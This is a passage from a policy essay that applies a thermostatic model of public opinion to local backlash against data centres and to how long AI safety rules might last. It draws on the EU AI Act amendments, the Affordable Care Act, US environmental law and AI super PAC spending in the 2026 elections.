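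Other surveys seem to support the recovery. In *'Green on Green'* (2005), Warren, Lumsden and colleagues found that strong majorities of people living near existing wind farms in Scotland and Ireland favoured them, while people near proposed sites were somewhat more doubtful. In *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (2019), Hoen, Firestone and colleagues surveyed about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a turbine and found that 57% viewed it positively and 8% negatively.

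But surveys like these compare different communities at different stages, and opposition determines which projects get built. Suppose developers propose wind farms in ten villages of equal size. Support is 30% in five of them and 60% in the other five, and only the second group gets turbines. Average support is 45% while the projects are proposals and 60% near the finished wind farms, although nobody has changed their mind. People who hate the turbines may also move away and sell their houses to buyers who don't mind them. Following the same residents from before the announcement until well after construction would avoid the first problem and reduce the second.

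The same selection will affect data centres. More than 500 local restrictions are in force, so companies will build mainly where people object least. A 2035 survey of people living near data centres could show little opposition for that reason alone.

Even if the U-shape is real, it would not contradict the thermostatic model, because it describes how people feel about one project as it moves from plan to operation, while the model describes how they respond to the total amount built. Residents could come to like the first wind farm and still vote against a second.

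### Why opinion took different courses

| | Data centre | Driverless taxi | Wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | AI companies and distant users; local taxpayers in some places | Local riders | Electricity customers everywhere; landowners who collect rent |
| What neighbours put up with | Higher bills, noise, water use | Blocked streets, accidents, lost driving jobs | Noise and a changed view |
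| Can a resident decline? | No | Yes as a passenger, no as a pedestrian | No |
| Can residents judge whether it works? | Barely | Yes, on the street or in the car | Partly, once the turbines turn |

The people inconvenienced by driverless taxis live among the passengers and are often passengers themselves. A data centre's neighbours gain nothing as users from having it nearby, because a chatbot works equally well from a data centre in another state. They also can't try the data centre out, and when it runs perfectly they notice only its noise.

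Tax revenue is the main exception, and it can be large. According to Gradient Flow, Microsoft expected to pay Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026, or about $700 for each of the village's 28,000 residents. The Next Web's *Most Americans don’t want an AI data centre next door* reports that data-centre taxes in Loudoun County, Virginia, have nearly doubled school spending while homeowners' rates have fallen. Yet most people in northern Virginia, which includes Loudoun, told the VCU pollsters that they opposed more data centres. They may value what the taxes pay for and still think they have enough data centres, which would be consistent with a thermostatic response.

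President Trump wrote in October that unpopular data centres had become "extremely popular" once developers struck a financial deal, and he urged companies to pay communities a dividend. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. Most answers fell between $10,000 and $100,000, but 22% of non-supporters would require more than $1 million. Some of them were probably refusing to name a price. Gradient Flow says that a bigger offer can look like an attempt to buy consent.

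### Would the backlash end if building slowed?

Data centres remain after building stops, so a slowdown would keep this kind of opposition from growing but would not reverse it. Suppose a county wants six data centres and has ten, with four more proposed. Its relative preference (R), the number it wants minus the number it has, is 6 − 10 = −4. If the developers withdraw all four proposals, the county still has ten and R is still −4. R returns to zero only if four centres close or residents come to want ten. Electricity bills would not drop either, because customers keep paying for power lines long after they are built.

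Opposition would ease sooner if people are reacting to proposals, as the first half of the U-shape suggests. When no developer is asking for land, there is no hearing to attend and little for local news to report. This is plausible because awareness grew together with opposition. In that case, I would expect the share strongly opposed to fall first, since people who no longer face a project have less reason to feel strongly about one.

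Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent for the data centre industry. American utilities have started very few reactors since the 1970s, yet 53% of Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they would oppose one in their area. Opposition is down from its peak of 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001, but decades with almost no construction did not remove it. Emmet Penney, a historian of nuclear power, told Heatmap that he sees the same "fear of bigness" in the opposition to reactors and to data centres.

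Restrictions can outlast the public sentiment behind them. New York's pause is temporary, but WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes how governments use the time to write lasting rules. In November, voters in Granville and Piqua, Ohio, approved outright bans, and a Wisconsin community now requires a vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Repealing a ban takes a campaign, and hardly anyone would have a reason to run one during a lull in building.

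The campaigners are also likely to remain, because such groups had other causes before data centres and will have others afterwards. Mahoney traces the current movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site, and to an older struggle over who lives beside industry. Politicians have also learned from the elections. Virtually all of the 579 advertisements that mentioned data centres in close 2026 races were negative, according to POLITICO, and Data Center Watch reports that candidates in several states blamed their defeats on having supported a project.

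Local bans may not slow building overall. A property specialist told CoStar in July that developers would turn to "reliably friendly jurisdictions like Texas and Virginia". Texas announced a moratorium within weeks, and by October a Virginia senator had proposed one lasting three years. A pause in one state may therefore spread the backlash to another by moving construction there.

Backlash against data centres therefore seems only partly self-limiting. Slower building would probably calm opinion in places with no new proposals, but bans and opposition groups would persist, and people who think their area already has too many data centres would still object. Driverless taxis show that backlash need not grow with deployment, at least when local people can use the product and see that it works.

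Oregon is a good place to test the first part of this. In August 2026, two-thirds of its voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centres (VanderHart, 2026), and in October the state paused permits. If the pollster repeats the question during the pause and support for blocking them has fallen relative to similar states without a pause, that would be the first clear thermostatic response to a restriction on AI infrastructure. Ireland could provide the reverse test, since it recently ended a de facto three-year halt on connecting data centres to its grid.

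## How long AI safety rules would last under a thermostatic public

When government acts, a thermostatic public asks for less further action, but two American cases suggest that the new rules usually survive. Demand for more environmental regulation fell during the 1970s, as did support for government health coverage around the time of the Affordable Care Act, yet both sets of laws survived attempts to undo them, and support recovered. By contrast, the EU postponed the main obligations of its AI Act in 2026, while most Europeans still wanted careful regulation.

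### What delay does

Public opinion and policy form a loop in which each responds to the other. Government takes time to respond because legislators have to notice the demand, draft a bill and pass it. By then people may want something different.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let g be unmet demand for regulation and k the strength of government's response:

g(t+1) = g(t) − k·g(t−1)

In each period, the government changes policy by k times the previous period's demand. The table uses the scale from the earlier worked example, where the median citizen wants 60 and the law provides 40. The figures are invented for illustration.

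| Period | Unmet demand, k = 0.8 | Regulation, k = 0.8 | Unmet demand, k = 0.2 | Regulation, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 56 | 16 | 44 |
| 4 | −12 | 72 | 12 | 48 |
| 5 | −15.2 | 75.2 | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| 6 | −5.6 | 65.6 | 6.4 | 53.6 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 55.4 |

With a strong response, demand has almost disappeared by period 3. But legislators are still responding to the demand of 20 they saw in period 2, so they add another 16 points of regulation and overshoot. The public then wants less regulation, legislators react late to that too, and by period 7 the public wants more again. With a weak response, demand shrinks steadily and never reverses.

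Demand overshoots only if government responds both strongly and late. If government reacted to current demand with k = 0.8, demand would fall from 20 to 4 and then to 0.8, never turning negative. With the delay, and with demand at 20 in each of the first two periods, demand eventually turns negative whenever k is above 0.25. At k = 1 the swings continue forever, and above that they grow.

Slow legislation avoids the swings, but in the right-hand columns regulation is still below what the public wants after seven periods, and a serious AI accident could happen in the meantime. The model also leaves out a lot, including that real legislatures do nothing for years and then pass a large bill, and that the preferred level (P*) moves. Nobody has estimated k for AI.

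### Weaker demand or a demand for repeal?

When unmet demand drops from 20 to 4, the median citizen still wants slightly more regulation. That citizen wants less regulation only when unmet demand falls below zero, and even then may not want to repeal the law.

In period 4, regulation is at 72, 12 points more than the median citizen wants. Full repeal would return it to 40, 20 points less than they want. A median citizen who minds too much regulation as much as too little would rather keep the law. The same is true at the peak of 75.2, when regulation is 15.2 points too high. So people can tell pollsters that there is too much regulation and still oppose politicians who try to abolish it.

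A poll that offers only "more", "less" and "about right" can't distinguish people who want to trim a law from those who want to repeal it. Pollsters need to ask about repeal separately, as they did with health care.

### Environmental regulation from Nixon to Reagan

In the early 1970s Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, and President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency. Public demand for more environmental protection then declined. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought government spent too little on the environment fell from 61% in 1973 to 48% in 1980. The question is about spending rather than rules, and inflation and oil shortages probably contributed to the fall.

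Demand for more spending had weakened, but there was little sign that the public wanted less. In 1980, only about 15% of Americans thought the government spent too much on the environment, and about three times as many wanted it to spend more.

President Reagan's administration set out to loosen environmental regulation, and Anne Gorsuch, his first head of the EPA, cut the agency's budget by about a fifth. Public support for regulation grew. In polls by the *New York Times* and CBS News, the share who agreed that environmental standards cannot be too high, whatever the cost, rose from 45% in 1981 to 58% in 1983 and 66% in 1986. By 1990, 71% of respondents to the General Social Survey thought government spent too little on the environment.

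Disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 may explain some of the later rise. They can't explain the increase by 1983, though an improving economy might have contributed to it.

Congress responded as well. Gorsuch resigned in 1983 during a congressional investigation of the EPA's toxic-waste programme, and the next year Congress tightened the law on hazardous waste. In 1987 it overrode Reagan's veto of a clean-water bill by 401–26 in the House and 86–14 in the Senate.

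The main statutes therefore outlasted both the fall in public demand and a hostile president, but their deadlines were less secure. The 1970 law required carmakers to cut some pollutants by 90% within about five years, and regulators and Congress postponed those limits several times before Reagan took office.

### The Affordable Care Act

Gallup has long asked whether the federal government is responsible for making sure all Americans have health coverage. The share answering yes fell from 69% in 2006 to 47% in 2009 and 42% in 2013, then rose to 52% in 2016 and 56% in 2017.

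The timing only partly fits a thermostat. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, so most of the fall came before there was a law to react to. People may instead have reacted to Obama's election and the debate over his plans, as the implied thermostat predicts. But that theory doesn't easily explain the recovery, which began while Obama was still president.

House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal all or part of the Act while Obama could veto the bills. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 made repeal a real possibility. That month the health research organisation KFF asked Americans what Trump and Congress should do with the law:

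- 30% wanted to expand it.
- 19% wanted to carry it out as it stood.
- 17% wanted to scale it back.
- 26% wanted to repeal it entirely.

While 43% of people wanted the law to do less and 30% wanted it to do more, only about a quarter wanted to repeal it entirely. A politician who took the 43% as a mandate for repeal would have misjudged the public.

Gallup found that approval of the Affordable Care Act rose from 42% in November 2016 to 55% in April 2017, once repeal had become a real possibility. The law had barely changed in those five months, so people can't have been responding to a new policy level (P). They had probably begun to compare keeping the law with losing it.

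The Senate rejected the last repeal bill of that summer by 51 votes to 49. In December 2017 Congress abolished the penalty for going without insurance, one of the least popular parts of the Act. The law survived in reduced form, roughly as one would expect from the KFF figures, but a single senator could have changed the outcome.

AI safety rules would probably have fewer defenders than the Affordable Care Act or clean air rules. Millions of people knew they could lose the insurance they had because of the Act, and people can see smog clear. But if testing stops a dangerous AI model from causing a disaster, nobody knows who would have been hurt. Rules on hiring software or children's chatbots have more obvious beneficiaries, so they may be easier to defend than rules against catastrophic accidents.

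### Why the EU eased its AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its obligations were due to begin later. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to solve problems in applying the Act and to lighten its burden (Niestadt, 2026). Parliament approved the final version of the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, approved them later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

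The biggest change was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments also softened some duties but added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

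There is no sign that the EU did this because public support for regulation had fallen. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports an EU-wide survey, released the day after Parliament's vote, in which 80% said AI development should be carefully regulated for safety even if this constrains developers. Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible. The European Commission published the 80% figure as a key finding. The health-technology site HTN reports that 79% of respondents in the same survey said digital policy should be a high or very high priority for the EU.

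One survey can't show a trend, and its question measures something closer to P* than to relative preference (R). Still, a legislature following public opinion would have had no reason to loosen the law. The public also had little to react against, because the rules on high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply.

*The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, gives several other reasons. The Commission had concluded that regulation was damaging Europe's competitiveness. The United States was threatening high tariffs, and the digital industry had raised its spending on lobbying in Brussels by more than a third in two years, to €151 million a year. Standards bodies had also missed their deadlines, so companies lacked the detailed technical standards they needed to comply.

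Even without lobbying, late standards would have justified some delay. Critics disagree about how much the EU conceded. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the civil liberties group ECNL, objects to the rollback but says negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals. Before the Commission published its plan, more than 133 organisations and experts urged it not to reopen the Act, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

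PISM attributes the ban on sexual images to the scandal over such images produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The EU thus tightened the Act on a subject that had caused public outrage and loosened deadlines that few people pay attention to. Public opinion may protect the parts of an AI law that people can picture, while officials and lobbyists decide the rest.

The digital-rights network EDRi warns in *AI Omnibus deal* that EU digital laws could now be permanently open to pressure whenever safeguards become inconvenient. If European opinion is thermostatic and people noticed the change, more of them should now say that the rules are not strict enough. The German government asked that question about the proposed AI Act in a 2023 survey, and repeating it would be a good test.

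### What the 2026 elections showed

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the November 2026 American elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network that shares its name with a polling company, wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic. Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) that some of the industry's money was meant to punish lawmakers who promoted state AI rules.

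The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation in Bores's place.

AI groups then mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where allies of Leading the Future spent over $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline",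 won the race.

White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But much of that money came from crypto companies, which spent $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone, so the count is weak evidence about AI.

The swing to the Democrats also makes it harder to tell how much AI affected the results. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. One was an Alabama Republican who had won his primary with $960,000 in support from Public First's network. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their positions on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats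 in key races, but a general reaction against the president's party would have produced many of the same results.

A high success rate would not have shown much either. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined the claim by Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, that it had backed the winner in 92% of its races. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

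The elections therefore show that close ties to the AI industry can lose candidates votes, at least where data centres are unpopular. They don't yet show that public opinion changes federal law. Local ballot measures changed the rules on data centres directly, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. Lobbyists will also have more influence over the wording of a bill than over an election, because fewer people follow the drafting. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left.

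### Voluntary rules and the demand for law

Companies can also reduce demand for regulation by restraining themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom press for environmental rules. Learning about fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

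The thermostatic model can describe this if people count private restraint as part of P. In the earlier example, voluntary rules that people saw as worth 10 points would lower R from 20 to 10, just as the testing law did. If the companies later abandon those rules, R returns to 20, but by then legislators may have moved on to another subject.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) suggests that support for a law might fall in this way because people think the private sector is already managing the problem. With AI, private action could also increase support. A laboratory that stops training a model because it might be dangerous gives people evidence that AI is dangerous, which could raise P* by more than the pause reduces R.

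In Egorov and Harstad's theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), when a regulator is present, a firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, while activists continue boycotts to make such rules more likely. They also find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. If AI companies behave like the firm in the model, they should make more commitments when legislation looks likely and fewer as it becomes less likely.

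Companies' views on regulation can change. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that AI should be regulated and in May 2025 that no regulation was needed.

No one seems to have run an AI version of the environmental experiments. Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for state laws, telling one group that a single laboratory has paused training, another that every leading laboratory has agreed to the same safety rules, and a third that independent inspectors check the companies' promises. Distrust might weaken the effect, because most Americans in Pew's polls have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly.

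If the environmental result carries over to AI, a pause by one laboratory would do little to reduce demand for regulation, but an agreement among all of them could reduce it considerably. A company that sincerely wants regulation might therefore weaken public support for it by joining a successful industry agreement. The company could avoid this by asking legislators to make the agreement binding. Such a law would also be easier to pass, since the companies would already be doing most of what it required.

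### Legislating early or waiting

The case for legislating while public demand is high is that demand may not last. Brookings describes a cycle, seen with cars, television and the internet, in which problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers act. A law passed at that point remains in force after attention fades, and its opponents then need a majority to repeal it. The best example is the environmental laws of the early 1970s, which Congress passed in a few years and which were still in force when demand fell.

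Early legislation also gives companies time to adapt to the rules and develop an interest in preserving them. PISM argues that European companies that had invested in complying with the AI Act lost a predictable environment and a possible advantage over competitors when the EU postponed it. Companies that have paid to comply with a safety law could become its allies.

The argument for waiting is that fear is a poor guide to how strict a law should be. In the earlier example, an accident raised the level of regulation people wanted from 60 to 75. If the legislature goes straight to 75 and the fear then fades, the law is 15 points stricter than people want. If it stops at 60, people are dissatisfied for a while but have no reason to want less regulation later.

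In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects that once an AI issue becomes prominent, policy will follow the public's general mood, including its feelings about the economy, more than the merits of particular rules. He recommends trying to keep subjects that need precise rules, such as the safety of the most advanced models, from becoming prominent, and settling them early through compromise. For subjects that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, he recommends preparing workable policies in advance.

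Leicht recognises the objection that delaying the public's say is undemocratic, and replies that voters can judge their representatives' record afterwards. He also considers the complaint that companies will compromise only under public pressure. He thinks the prospect of harsher, populist rules later should be enough to get them to negotiate.

The European experience counts against relying on quiet compromise, because rules that few people have heard of are easier to weaken as well as easier to agree on. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and the EU took three years to adopt it. Although the law was neither rushed nor a response to panic, the EU postponed its main obligations before they took effect.

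The two arguments conflict less if legislators use a period of high public demand to establish basic duties and give an agency the power to enforce them, and leave technical thresholds for later. They should also be wary of fixed dates that depend on unfinished standards, since opponents will have a good reason to reopen the law if the standards are late. A duty to publish a safety plan, like the one in California's law, can take effect before technical standards are finished.

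### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

The form of a rule affects how easily a later government can undo it. This table covers federal rules in the United States.

| Form | How government can undo it | Example | How it can weaken without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months | Officials give it low priority |
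| Agency rule | The agency writes a new rule and justifies it in court, or Congress cancels a recent rule by simple majority | In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a car-safety rule | The agency loses staff or stops enforcing |
| Statute | Both houses pass a repeal and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | The Affordable Care Act survived in 2017 | Congress postpones deadlines, removes penalties or cuts funds |

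An executive order is the quickest kind of rule to issue and the easiest to undo, so it suits an emergency better than a long-term safety regime. If the public is thermostatic, people who hear about the order may also become less supportive of further rules, which would make it harder to pass a longer-lasting statute.

An agency rule takes longer to remove because the agency must give reasons that satisfy a court. In the 1983 case, the Supreme Court found that regulators had not adequately explained why they were dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. But what an agency does also depends on its leaders and budget. Gorsuch cut back the EPA's work without any change in the law.

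A statute is the hardest kind of rule to repeal. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. Republicans could try to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act with a simple majority because a special procedure exempts budget measures from the filibuster. A requirement to test AI models has little effect on the budget, so passing or repealing one would normally take 60 votes. The difficulty of passing such a law is one reason presidents turn to executive orders.

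Congress could also preempt many state AI laws at once with a single statute, even if state legislatures had protected those laws from their own successors.

Resistance to repeal can also be harmful. If government in the delay model could add rules but never remove them, the strong response would leave regulation stuck at 75.2, more than 15 points above what the public wants. That would be useful if people had relaxed while AI remained dangerous, but harmful if the rules were badly designed or outdated, which is a serious possibility with a technology that changes this quickly.

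Legislators sometimes deal with that risk by giving a law an expiry date. This is hazardous for safety rules under a thermostatic public because, if the rules work, few people will be asking for more of them when the date arrives, and opponents can win by doing nothing. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004 even though polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it. A compulsory review every few years, with the law staying in force unless legislators vote to change it, would let them correct the rules without making the rules depend on public attention in a particular year.
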